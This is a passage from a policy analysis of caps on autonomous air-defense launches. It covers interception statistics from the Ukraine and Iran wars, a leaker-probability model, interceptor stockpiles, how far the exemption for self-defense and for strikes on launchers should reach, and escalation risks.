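This may be too optimistic, for two reasons. First, cluster warheads split into many small bombs on the way down. Roughly 50 of the Iranian missiles that got through Israel's defenses in 2026 carried them, according to Breaking Defense. Once a warhead opened, the inner layer of the defense faced dozens of targets, and ten opening together could produce hundreds. The main remedy, though, is to hit the missile before it opens, which takes one engagement. Second, Iran struck several of the radars that guide the defenses. With fewer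 radars, a defense has more trouble telling warheads from the spent boosters that fly alongside them, and may fire at more objects than it needs to.

Drones are also getting faster. On the same November night as Ukraine's 1,336-drone raid, Russia sent 158 drones at Ukraine, 77 of them with jet engines. Ukraine reported stopping 55 of the 77 jets (71 percent) and 76 of the other 81 drones (94 percent). By the night before December 5, jets made up 105 of 123 drones, according to Алєксєєв (2026), in *Росія атакувала Україну ракетами та 123 дронами*. The gap in interception rates seems fairly stable. Vivdych (2026), in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, found in the Air Force's data that defenders had stopped a smaller share of jets than of other drones three nights running.

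Faster drones leave less time for each decision, but speed alone doesn't raise the number of engagements per minute. A drone that flies twice as fast crosses those 15 kilometers in three minutes instead of six. Drones that take off a minute apart still arrive a minute apart, however fast they fly. A cap that worked for propeller drones might therefore still allow the right number of engagements against faster ones, but leave the officer too little time to approve the next shot.

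### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from governments at war. ABC News notes that nobody could independently verify the Russian count of 1,336. Russia's ministry also reports only the drones it claims to have shot down, so its figures don't show how many Ukraine launched. *Ukraine Launches Over 1,000 Drones Into Russia as Part of ‘Largest Attack’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, the ministry claimed 1,110 interceptions while Moscow's mayor said Ukraine had launched 1,600 drones. The gap of 490 doesn't show how many drones hit something, because some may have crashed or lost their way, and the two officials may have counted different hours. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, offers a rule of thumb that about 10 percent of drones get through. By that rule, 1,110 interceptions imply about 1,230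 launches, well below the mayor's 1,600.

The ambiguity of the word "intercepted" is a bigger problem for a cap than the possible exaggeration. Ukraine's Air Force usually reports drones that it has "neutralized" or "downed or suppressed", which includes drones jammed by electronic warfare units. It has sometimes reported the categories separately. In the raid of November 2024, it shot down 76 of 188 drones, and another 95 disappeared from radar. In February 2025 it intercepted 138 of 267, and 119 more failed to reach a target without anyone claiming to have shot them down, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *One killed as largest ever barrage of Russian drones attacks Ukraine* (2025). Some of the missing drones may have been decoys. If jamming doesn't count toward a cap, a claim of 250 drones stopped could mean half as many engagements.

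Interception counts can also understate how many engagements a defender needs, because they leave out those in which a crew fires at a drone and misses. A drafter needs the number of attempts, but governments prefer to publish successes.

Some errors come from arithmetic or incomplete data. Interfax-Ukraine's report of the March raid says that defenders stopped 718 of 729 drones and missiles in July 2025 and gives the rate as 96.9 percent, but those counts give 98.5 percent. CSIS counts 930 drones and 269 missiles fired by Iran at four Gulf states by the fourth day of the 2026 war, far fewer than the total of the governments' figures in Mills's list. The two cover slightly different sets of countries, but most of the gap seems to come from Kuwait. CSIS's data for Kuwait begin on March 6, but Kuwait had already reported 384 drones and 178 ballistic missiles by March 3. CSIS also couldn't tell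 whether the Gulf states were counting American interceptions as their own.

Even the number of hits on Israel is disputed. The Israeli military counted 36 missile hits on populated areas in June 2025, while JINSA counted as many as 57. Cicurel's estimate of 258 attempted interceptions assumes that the military's 36 hits were the 14 percent of attempts that failed. If 57 missiles had hit and the military's 86 percent success rate were right, there would have been about 407 attempts. The share of missiles engaged would then be 71 percent instead of 45, and the 40-missile wave would have needed 28 engagements instead of 18.

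A government that operates air defenses can use its own records instead. Its radars and command systems can record when each track appeared and when each defensive weapon fired. For each site, an analyst can count the incoming weapons that the site had to engage in every five-minute window of past raids and find the highest count. That number is much more relevant to the debate over an exemption than the nightly total. A legislature or treaty partner should ask to see it, because a military that wants a wide exemption has a reason to quote the largest total available.

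Even a perfect log records only the attacks an enemy chose to launch and was able to launch. Iran's salvos shrank after two days in 2026, and Breaking Defense suggests that strikes on its leadership may have left it unable to coordinate large raids. An enemy with its command intact could coordinate larger ones, so the worst window on record is a minimum for planning.

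## Calculating what a cap lets through

With an estimate of the worst few minutes, a planner can work out roughly how many missiles a given cap would let through. The cap only matters, or "binds", when

required launches per minute > autonomous launches allowed per minute + launches people can approve per minute

Otherwise the weapons fire just as they would have without it.

When the cap does bind, the cost shows up as leakers. If one interceptor hits with probability p and the crew fires n of them at a missile, the missile gets through only if all n miss, which has probability (1 − p)^n. Adding this up over every incoming missile gives the average number that get through:

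expected leakers = Σ (1 − p)^n

If nobody fires at a missile, n = 0 and the missile counts as one full leaker. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, by Atkinson and Kress, uses the same expression for the chance that a single missile leaks.

### Forty missiles in two minutes

In an example with invented numbers, a defense must engage 40 ballistic missiles within two minutes. It fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, whether or not the other misses. The cap allows 10 autonomous launches a minute. Four operators can each approve one more launch every 15 seconds, which adds 16 a minute.

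Without a cap, the defense makes 80 launches over two minutes. Each of the 40 incoming missiles has a 1 percent chance of getting through, so the expected number that get through is 0.4. With the cap, the defense can make only 26 of the 40 launches it needs each minute, or 52 over the two minutes.

The damage then depends on how the crew uses those 52 launches. If it keeps firing in pairs, it engages 26 missiles and has no interceptors left for the other 14, so about 14.3 get through. If it fires one interceptor at every missile and uses the remaining 12 for second shots, about 2.9 get through. Fewer get through because the first interceptor fired at a missile reduces the expected number getting through by 0.9, and the second by only 0.09.

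If the cap and the approvals count targets instead of launches, the crew may engage 52 targets. Only 40 are coming, so the cap doesn't stop the crew from firing two interceptors at each.

| Rule and firing policy | Launches | Expected leakers | Chance that nothing gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, two at each missile | 80 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Launches count, crew fires in pairs | 52 | 14.3 | 0% |
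| Launches count, crew spreads its shots | 52 | 2.9 | 5% |
| Targets count for the cap, launches count for approvals | 72 | 1.1 | 31% |
| Targets count for both | 80 | 0.4 | 67% |

Every capped row has the same limit of 10 a minute. For a crew that fires in pairs, raising the limit to 12 would mean about two fewer leakers, while spreading the shots would mean about eleven fewer. Negotiators who argued only about the number would be focusing on the less important part of the rule. A weapon programmed to always fire in pairs would also need new software before it could operate safely under a cap on launches.

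The last column uses a stricter standard from Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999), the probability that a defense stops every missile. One of his examples sets the goal at 80 percent. To reach that here, the crew would have to fire a third interceptor at half of the missiles, for a total of 100 launches. The number of launches a defense "requires" therefore depends partly on how much damage its government will accept.

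### When interceptors fail together

The example assumes that interceptors miss independently, which flatters the second shot. Wilkening separates ordinary misses from "common mode" failures, which spoil every shot at a target. The radar may never track the missile, for example, or the command system may fail to pass the track to the interceptors. More interceptors don't help with either. He multiplies the whole chance of a kill by the chance that nothing of this kind goes wrong:

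chance of a kill = P(track) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If P(track) is 95 percent, the uncapped defense leaks 2.4 missiles instead of 0.4, and the capped defense that spreads its shots leaks 4.8 instead of 2.9. Both leak about two more missiles, so the difference the cap makes hardly changes. In the extreme case, the second interceptor always misses when the first one does, perhaps because both have the same fault. An uncapped defense and a capped defense that fires once at each missile then both leak four. Correlated failures therefore weaken the case against a cap, even though they let more missiles through.

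The 90 percent figure is probably optimistic too. At Al Udeid, about 30 Patriot interceptors stopped 13 of 14 missiles, which fits each interceptor having roughly a 70 percent chance of a hit if the misses were independent, though one raid of 14 missiles is a tiny sample. At 70 percent, the uncapped defense lets through 3.6 missiles, and the capped defense lets through 9.5 even if it spreads its shots.

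A crew that spreads its shots under this cap gives up 28 second shots, each of which would have stopped p(1 − p) missiles on average, where p is the chance that an interceptor hits. The loss is largest, at seven missiles, when interceptors hit half the time, and it shrinks as they get better or worse. Wilkening estimates that each Patriot shot in the 1991 Gulf War had a 9 to 25 percent chance of hitting, and possibly lower. At 25 percent, more than 22 of the 40 missiles get through even without a cap.

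The fire-control radar sets another limit. It has to track the targets and communicate with the interceptors in flight, and Wilkening warns that later shots may become less accurate when it has too many to handle. He treats four shots per target as a reasonable maximum. If the radar in the example could guide only 25 launches a minute, a cap of 26 or more would have no effect, so a drafter should ask for the radar's limit before proposing a number.

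### Waiting to see a miss

A crew can save launches by firing one interceptor, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss, a method known as shoot-look-shoot. In the example, this takes an average of 1.1 interceptors per missile, or 44 in total, which fits within the 52 launches and brings the expected number of leakers back to 0.4.

Atkinson and Kress studied this tactic for defenders who want to save interceptors. They proved that a crew with a fixed limit on interceptors per missile uses the fewest on average by spreading them over as many salvos as time allows, with any larger salvo at the end. A crew that is certain to run out does best by firing one at a time. These results also apply to a cap on launches, because a capped crew with full launchers is in the same position as one that is short of ammunition. In Atkinson and Kress's numerical examples, the first chance to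 look brings most of the benefit and the second adds much less.

Shoot-look-shoot requires time to check the result of the first shot, and the cap leaves less of it. Without a cap, the 40 first shots could leave almost together. Under the cap, even if the crew can use each minute's allowance at the start of that minute, the last of the 40 leaves after 75 seconds. In the remaining 45 seconds, the interceptor has to reach its target, the radar has to assess the result, and an operator may have to approve another launch. Wilkening assumes that the lower layer of a missile defense has no time for a second look. Shoot-look-shoot therefore helps more against slow drones than against ballistic missiles in their last minute of flight.

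### How fast people can approve

The 15-second approval time affects the result as much as the cap does. To reach 80 launches, the four operators have to approve 60 of them in two minutes, so each operator has to approve one every eight seconds. If they can do that, the cap doesn't reduce the number of launches. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the crew can make only 36 launches, fewer than one per missile, and at least 7.6 missiles get through.

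There seems to be no good public measurement of how long an air defense officer takes to approve a shot during a raid. The closest evidence is Bode and Watts's account, in which an operator may have a few seconds to object. An operator who decided that fast could meet the eight-second target, but would have almost no time to question the computer's findings. The first approvals might take longest, because a raid can come after hours of boredom. If the operators needed 30 seconds to understand the raid before approving anything, they would lose eight launches.

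The leaker formula counts missiles that get through but not shots at the wrong target, such as the British Tornado in 2003, so it makes careless approval look like pure gain. Suppose the screen in the example also shows two friendly aircraft that the computer has labeled as missiles. A crew that approves everything within eight seconds lets through about 2.5 fewer missiles than a careful crew that spreads its shots, but it also fires at both aircraft.

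A military that reports a fast approval time should therefore also have to report how often its operators reject false targets in the same test, because otherwise the easiest way to meet the standard is to stop checking them.

### Interceptors per target

Two interceptors per missile is close to what the Patriot crews fired at Al Udeid, but some crews have needed many more. An AFP report from May 2026, carried by SpaceWar, says stopping one ballistic missile can take several Patriots. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* describes defenders using 10 or 11 interceptors for one missile and eight Patriots for one drone. The article links this heavy use to Iranian damage to at least a dozen American and allied radars and satellite terminals.

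Those are probably worst cases, since the article doesn't report how often they happened. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an analysis of American munitions stocks at the April 2026 ceasefire, finds that US forces rarely used their most expensive interceptors against cheap drones, although Gulf states may have done so early in the war. Firing ten interceptors at one missile also suggests something had gone badly wrong, because if a crew needs ten shots for a 99 percent chance of a kill, each shot has only about a 37 percent chance.

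Even occasional cases like these are a serious problem for a cap on launches. At ten interceptors per missile, the 52 launches in the example would cover only five missiles. The cap covers fewer missiles when an enemy has damaged the radars, which is when a tighter limit does the most harm. A cap on engagements avoids this problem, but it lets a crew fire any number of interceptors at one target. A drafter might add a separate limit of four per target, which a commander could raise if radars were down.

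### When the interceptors run out first

A crew can't fire interceptors it doesn't have. Its stock runs out before the cap binds if

interceptors ready to fire < (autonomous launches allowed per minute + approved launches per minute) × minutes

In the example, that means fewer than 52 ready interceptors. A battery of THAAD, the US Army system that stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot, has 48 interceptors, eight on each of six launchers, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. If one battery faced the 40 missiles alone, about 3.3 would get through with or without the cap.

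Iran exploited this kind of limit in October 2024. According to *Shallow Ramparts*, a study by the American think tank FPRI, Iran coordinated its launches so that Israel had no chance to reload, and aimed most of the missiles at one air base, Nevatim. Thirty-two missiles got through there. The defenders had no cap, but they faced more missiles than they could engage.

National stocks are small compared with what most caps would permit. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* gives CSIS's estimates for the United States in 2026:

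| Interceptor | Before the Iran war | April 8 ceasefire | July 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About 2,300 | 1,030 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | 452 | 232–262 | 234–278 |

At ten autonomous launches a minute, a single site could fire the entire prewar stock of Patriots in under four hours without exceeding its cap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US forces fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors in 2026 to defend Israel alone. The prewar THAAD stock should have been fewer than 384, though the THAAD figures are rough. CSIS had earlier counted 534 interceptors delivered to the United States, which reportedly fired more than 150 in June 2025 and received no new ones before the war.

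Ukraine is an example of a country with few interceptors left. President Zelensky said in October 2026 that it needed to intercept about 150 ballistic missiles a month and was receiving 12 Patriot interceptors (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). At ten launches a minute, Ukraine would use up those 12 interceptors in 72 seconds.

The results got worse through the year:

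- On June 15, Patriot batteries shot down 15 of the 19 ballistic missiles aimed at Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Patriot missiles run low, Ukraine scrambles for alternatives* (2026).
- On August 1, Ukraine stopped one of 27, "simply because there are no interceptors for the Patriot systems", as Zelensky put it in Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026).
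- On October 14, it stopped almost none, according to a CNN source quoted in Meduza's *Kyiv has run out of missiles for its Patriot air defense systems* (2026).
- From September through November, it stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8 percent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

Zelensky has an obvious reason to stress the shortage when he asks for more interceptors, but the low counts come from Ukraine's Air Force, which has little reason to understate its successes.

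Ukraine intercepted more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October, of which only 11 were Iskander-M or KN-23 ballistic missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Against drones, Ukrainian forces can also use mobile gun crews, aircraft and electronic warfare. According to RUSI, American and allied guns fired about 509,500 rounds in 16 days of the Iran war at a cost of around $25 million, while missile interceptors cost at least $19 billion. A defense that relies on guns is much more likely to reach a cap before it runs out of ammunition.

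Commanders who are short of interceptors already limit their own fire. *Ukraine's Patriot crews are rationing missiles mid-attack* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Air Force confirmed the rationing. According to a JINSA report described by Fox News, Israel also showed signs of rationing in 2026, when it let some cluster-munition threats through to save its more advanced interceptors. Freddy Khoueiry, a security analyst quoted in The New Arab's *Missile maths* (2026), expected a long war to force defenders to save interceptors for missiles headed toward cities and critical infrastructure.

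Rationing resembles a cap, except that commanders decide whether to fire based on what an incoming missile is likely to hit rather than how many shots they have fired in the last minute. It also gives them a reason to keep a person involved in each launch of an expensive interceptor, even if they don't worry about flash wars. A computer that fired two Patriots at every incoming missile would waste some of them on missiles headed for empty fields.

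Stocks don't always run out, though. RUSI's article warned in March that the United States was a month or less from exhausting its THAAD interceptors. At the ceasefire, the United States still had more than 230, and CSIS concluded that it had enough munitions for any plausible continuation of that war. The stocks lasted mainly because Iran's launches had dropped by more than 80 percent after the first week.

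A cap is most likely to limit engagements at the start of a war, when launchers are full and the enemy can still organize large salvos. Later, a shortage of interceptors may limit them more than the cap does, and stocks recover slowly. The United States makes about 600 Patriot interceptors a year, and CSIS expected no new THAAD interceptors for American forces until around April 2027.

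## Deciding where interception ends and counterattack begins

A defender who is running out of interceptors can instead destroy the enemy's launchers before they fire again. International law often permits this as self-defense, so exempting "self-defense" from the cap would let weapons select and bomb launch sites autonomously. Limiting the exemption to "interception" would leave that decision to a person.

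### Self-defense in international law

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law adds the conditions of necessity and proportionality. Force is necessary only if peaceful means would not stop the attack, the response is prompt, and its purpose is to end the attack rather than to punish it. Proportionality limits how much force a state may use, though lawyers disagree about how to measure it. Some compare the damage on the two sides, and others ask how much force it takes to stop the attack. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, combines these views, holding that the response should roughly match the attack unless its defensive aim justifies more.

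The International Court of Justice applied the test in a case about Iranian oil platforms. After a mine damaged an American warship, the United States destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft, and the court found this disproportionate. But a state may use a heavier weapon than its attacker did and may hit targets on the attacker's territory. A launcher is the direct source of an attack, so it is one of the easier targets to justify.

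Lawyers argue more about imminence, which concerns whether a state may use force before it is attacked. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, set out the classic test in 1841, requiring a threat that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, assumes that force is lawful when a threat meets this test. Kleczkowska considers the doctrine of anticipatory self-defense doubtful, and concludes that a human would have to authorize any such strike by an autonomous weapon.

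A missile in flight raises no such difficulty, because the attack began at launch. Kleczkowska calls the legality of automated missile defenses "indisputable".

Mistakes also have different consequences in interception and counterattack. Leys points out that a state claiming self-defense has to prove the facts, and that an honest mistake is generally no excuse. If a state's software bombs a truck that was never going to fire, the state has probably broken the Charter. Firing an interceptor at a false track usually just wastes the interceptor, although it can also destroy a friendly aircraft, as happened when a Patriot shot down an F-18 in 2003.

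### Hostile act and hostile intent

The standing rules of engagement for American forces are broader than Webster's test. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of the 2005 rules under the Freedom of Information Act. They define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these, where imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would impede the mission of US forces.

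Under the US rules of engagement, a commander who faces a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent has a right and an obligation to defend the unit. The rules call this unit self-defense, and it includes defending other US forces nearby. The response may exceed the attack in means and intensity, but not what is required for defense. The unit may also pursue attackers who continue to attack or threaten it.

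Suppose a missile is flying toward a US warship. Under these rules the captain may be able to intercept the missile, and may also be able to go beyond interception by firing at the truck that launched it, a second truck that is raising its missile, and a patrol boat that threatens force to keep the ship out of a strait.

Self-defense can account for much of the shooting in a war. Gaston (2017) writes that in conflicts like Afghanistan, most international soldiers who fired were responding to an ambush, a bomb or a suspected suicide bomber, and that their authority to fire typically came from self-defense, a hostile act or hostile intent. A cap that exempted self-defense would have exempted most of those shots, even if no one applied the term too broadly.

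The term "self-defense" is also ambiguous. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* distinguishes a state's right under Article 51 of the UN Charter from a person's right to protect their own life, a right that is almost absent from the law of armed conflict. A drafter who writes only "self-defense" leaves unclear which right the exemption covers.

Under the American rules, international agreements "may never be interpreted to limit US forces' right of self-defense". American lawyers would probably read an unwritten exemption into any cap, as wide as the definitions above. A drafter can reduce the conflict by making the cap govern who decides to use force rather than whether force is lawful. An officer could still order a strike on a launcher, but a weapon could not select one to strike by itself. A lawyer could reply that the delay in waiting for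 an officer's order also limits the right. Still, the Department of Defense lets commanders at every level add restrictions, and the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) describes controlling the transition from peace to war as one of the purposes of rules of engagement.

### Seven cases and four possible lines

A drafter could distinguish interception from counterattack by the target's motion, whether people are aboard, where the shot takes effect, or its purpose. The table shows whether each rule would exempt an autonomous shot.

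| Target | In flight toward a protected site? | Nobody aboard? | Effect lands outside enemy territory? | Meant to stop an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile descending on the base | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone still over enemy territory | Only if its course is clear | Yes | No | Probably |
| Missile in its first minutes of flight | Often too early to tell | Yes | Usually no | Yes, if it is aimed at the defender |
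| Crewed bomber that has not released its weapons | Yes, if it is approaching | No | Depends on its position | Arguable |
| Radar tracking a friendly aircraft | No | Usually no | Usually no | Arguable |
| Launcher that has just fired | No | Usually no | No | Yes, if it can fire again |
| Launcher preparing to fire | No | Usually no | No | Arguable |

None of the seven entries in the purpose column is a firm "no". Under a rule based on purpose, a determined lawyer could argue for an exemption in every case, which is the same problem as exempting "self-defense".

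A drone over enemy territory may be on its way to attack, or it may be on patrol and about to turn around. At 150 kilometers an hour, it needs 20 minutes to cover 50 kilometers, so a person usually has time to decide.

A missile in its first minutes of flight is a much harder case. The defender has good reason to shoot it down early, before it separates into several objects or a cluster warhead opens, and doing so is lawful if the missile is part of an attack on the defender. But the computer may not yet have enough data to predict where the missile is going, and the type of rocket doesn't reliably show whether it is a weapon. Iran fired two missiles at the island of Diego Garcia in 2026 that were most likely modified satellite launchers, according to Breaking Defense. Software that fired at every rising rocket could shoot down a satellite launch.

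The defender's interceptor would also have to be close to the launch site, perhaps on a drone in enemy airspace. A sensible rule would exempt the shot only once the missile's predicted impact area lies inside the protected area, and would require a human to decide on any earlier shot. The defender would lose some early shots under this rule, but could still try to intercept the missile with later layers of its defense.

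The American rules list possibilities to consider before firing at an airborne object such as a crewed bomber. The crew may be lost, in distress or defecting, or hijackers may have taken control. Radar can't determine any of this, but a bomber flying at 250 meters a second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometers, which gives an officer some time to find out. Any missile the bomber releases qualifies for the exemption by itself.

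A radar that locks onto an aircraft may be guiding a missile toward it, and Leys accepts that a pilot may lawfully fire first. But an enemy can also use a radar as bait. Leys imagines Hamas putting one on the roof of a school to lure Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds radars by itself and dives into them. The strike would destroy the school, the Harpy, and possibly the only data that could justify the attack.

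Leys proposes that drone swarms hold fire until they are hit, unless waiting would endanger human life. This nearly reverses the Pentagon's directive, which attaches looser conditions to defending uncrewed vehicles than crewed ones. Leys's rule makes sense for the radar, since a swarm can lose a tenth of its drones and keep operating. But it would also stop the swarm from shooting at the incoming missile, which seems needlessly strict because destroying a missile in the air rarely hurts anyone. The exception for human life is too loose, because it would let a weapon attack an artillery battery that is preparing to shell a town, the kind of strike that Kleczkowska reserves for a human.

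Whether a strike on a launcher is interception or counterattack depends on what the crew will do next. A truck that has just fired may be reloading or driving away empty. One with a raised missile may be about to fire, taking part in an exercise, or waiting for an order that may never come.

### What a machine can check in seconds

A target's motion is the easiest thing to check because air defense computers already predict where it is going, though their predictions can be wrong. Breaking Defense notes that many Iranian medium-range missiles now have warheads that maneuver on the way down, which makes the impact point harder to predict. The exemption should therefore use a predicted impact area with a margin of error.

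Only some targets are easy to check for people aboard. Nothing with a crew falls from space at the speed of a ballistic missile, but drones and cruise missiles can resemble crewed aircraft on radar, and Patriot's computer misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile. A computer can check where the effect will land by comparing the planned intercept point with a map, although wreckage keeps moving after the hit. Sensors can't measure purpose, so someone has to judge what the other side intends.

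A workable exemption would cover fire at an uncrewed weapon in flight whose predicted path ends inside the protected area. If the system can't tell whether a target has a crew, a person should decide. Strikes on radars and launchers would count toward the cap or need human approval, even when the law of self-defense allows them.

### The case for shooting the archer

Defense Secretary Hegseth described the 2026 campaign against Iran as "shooting the archer instead of the arrows", according to Kyiv Post's *Iran War an Endurance Race Between Missiles and Interceptors*. The arithmetic can favor this approach heavily. If a launcher would fire m more missiles, and the defense stops each with probability k, destroying the launcher prevents this many leakers:

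m × (1 − k)

A country without interceptors gains almost nothing from permission to intercept. If a launcher has four missiles left to fire, a defense that stops 99 percent of them lets through an average of 0.04. At the 8 percent rate that Ukraine achieved against ballistic and hypersonic missiles this autumn, an average of 3.7 get through.

The number of lives saved is harder to estimate. The 650 missiles that Iran fired at Israel in the first ten weeks of the 2026 war killed 24 people, by Breaking Defense's count, or about one person for every 27 missiles. At that rate, preventing a hundred launches saved three or four lives. Israel has good shelters and some of the best missile defenses in the world, so the figure would probably be higher elsewhere.

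Hunting missile launchers achieved little in the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003. The Spectator Australia's *Who's winning the missile war?* (2026) calls Israel's campaign of June 2025 arguably the first to succeed at scale. Iran fired more than 100 missiles on the first day of that war and about 65 on the night of June 15–16, according to Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), Iran had reportedly planned to respond with 1,000 missiles but had fired about 200 by the time of its report. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) attributed the shortfall to Israeli strikes on launchers and silos.

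Iran's missile fire fell faster in 2026 than in 2025. The United Arab Emirates reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days, then nine on the third day and twelve on the fourth. If it fired 2.5 interceptors at each missile, as The Spectator Australia assumes, the lower rate saved about 180 interceptors a day. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* said Iran's total missile fire had fallen 90 percent, compared with 82 percent over the first five days of the 2025 war, and that Iran had lost about 75 percent of its launch capacity.

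### Other reasons why Iran fired less

JINSA also predicted that Iran might lose the ability to hit Israel within about a week. Iran was still firing missiles and drones at its neighbors more than two months later, and estimates of its losses shrank:

- During the campaign, a senior Israeli officer counted 260 to 290 of roughly 410 to 440 launchers as destroyed or unusable, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran*. That is between 59 and 71 percent.
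- In April, American intelligence judged that about half of the launchers were intact, as Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN. Israeli officials thought about 25 percent were operational, but Ynet's *US intelligence* explains that they left out buried launchers, which the American count may have included.
- In May, American intelligence found that Iran still fielded about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile facilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

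By mid-November, Iran had an estimated 1,500 to 2,500 missiles and was rebuilding its stockpile, according to i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026).

If Iran permanently lost only 30 percent of its launchers, those losses alone can't explain a 90 percent fall in launches. The Philadelphia Inquirer report suggests that blocked tunnels explain part of the drop. American forces were short of bunker-busting bombs, so they sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance can't fire until somebody digs it out.

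The breakdown in Iran's command may also have contributed. CSIS adds that Iran may have been saving missiles and launchers, and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Express Tribune (2026), thought it "quite possible" that Iran was preserving launchers and relying more on drones. Israeli intelligence reported that missile crews were deserting and refusing orders. Individual launcher kills should also be interpreted with some caution, since Janes noticed that a launcher in a June 2025 Israeli strike video was a type that can't reach Israel.

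Attacks on launchers and their bases probably caused much of the fall, at least for a while. But this is weak evidence for exempting such attacks from a cap. Tunnel entrances don't move, so planners can choose them months ahead. According to CSIS, American forces began with a long-standing target list, and adding new targets took time because people had to identify and validate them. None of these accounts shows that the campaign depended on weapons choosing launchers by themselves.

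A narrow exemption would delay a campaign against launchers only by the time needed for approval. A missile flying at 300 meters a second takes more than five minutes to reach a launcher 100 kilometers away, so an officer who needs 30 seconds to approve the shot adds about a tenth to the total. The delay matters more for a drone already circling above the launcher, but keeping drones there requires control of the air. Israel and the United States had that control over much of Iran. Ukraine has the most to gain from destroying launchers, but it doesn't control the air over Russia and is therefore badly placed to destroy them.

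### How launcher strikes could feed on each other

Two countries in a crisis might both exempt strikes on launchers that are "preparing to fire" from the cap. One country moves its launchers out of their bases to make them harder to hit. The other's software classifies this as preparation and destroys one, killing the crew. The first country's software then attacks the launcher that fired, and a flash war could begin.

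If both countries exempt only interception, their software has nothing to shoot at until somebody launches a weapon. A successful interception then stops the weapon without killing anyone on the other side or giving that side's software a new reason to fire. This is the best argument for limiting the exemption to interception, and it holds even if the machines make no mistakes.

Striking a launcher also gives the other government a legal claim to self-defense. Leys argues that the law may be less clear when a weapon attacks without a direct human order, because the International Court of Justice has distinguished sending fighters from supplying weapons. A government whose soldiers have just been killed is unlikely to wait for a ruling before it responds.

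Threatening launchers can also make their owner more dangerous. JINSA strongly favors striking launchers, but it warned that Iran might gamble on one large barrage if it expected to lose its missiles anyway. The Spectator Australia wrote that the strikes had presumably pushed Iran toward small units authorized in advance to fire, sometimes acting on their own initiative. Both problems become much worse if some of the launchers might carry nuclear weapons.

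Neither war with Iran produced an automated exchange of this kind. Launcher strikes didn't start those wars either, since they were part of larger attacks that Israel and the United States had already decided to make. The escalation argument is therefore strongest in a crisis. It is weaker once a war is under way, when a commander might reasonably let weapons hunt launchers in a set area for a set number of hours. That permission should expire automatically. Leys suggests a similar limit for a weapon that has lost contact with its commanders. It would stop hunting and return to a defensive posture after perhaps 72 hours without confirmation that the war is still going on.

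## Preventing attacks from being labeled self-defense

Commanders will be tempted to stretch an exemption limited to interception when they want to do something the cap forbids. If a strike on a launcher needs an officer's approval and a defensive shot doesn't, everyone involved has a reason to describe more shots as defensive. Older restrictions on force have had this problem. Humans ordered the strikes in the best-documented cases, so those cases can't tell us how autonomous weapons would behave. They are still relevant as evidence of how people treat an exception, because people will write the target lists and settings that the weapons follow.

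### Somalia

In 2013, the Obama administration tightened its rules for strikes outside war zones and required "near certainty" that a strike would hurt no civilians, according to Good Morning America. The administration also held that the 2001 law authorizing force against al-Qaeda covered only some members of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting Somalia's government. But strikes in defense of American troops and their partners did not go through the normal vetting.

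In July 2015, drones spotted al-Shabaab fighters gathering near the town of Baraawe. "Massing provides targets, and targets get struck," a senior official said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. airstrikes in Somalia signal a more direct role against Shabab* (2015), but U.S. Africa Command said its strikes had defended African Union troops from imminent attack.

*War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (Gaston, 2019) reports that American aircraft killed an estimated 150 people at an al-Shabaab training camp in March 2016. In the Department of Defense's *Shabab DOD Statement* (2016), a spokesman said that fighters about to leave the camp had posed an imminent threat. He added that strikes in "tactical defense" of ground units didn't require the usual analysis of whether the targets belonged to al-Qaeda. Later that year, the administration declared all of al-Shabaab a lawful target. Two former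 officials quoted in Just Security's *Still at War* argue that it did so because the press had revealed the self-defense strikes. If they are right, the government changed its targeting rule to cover strikes it had been justifying as self-defense.

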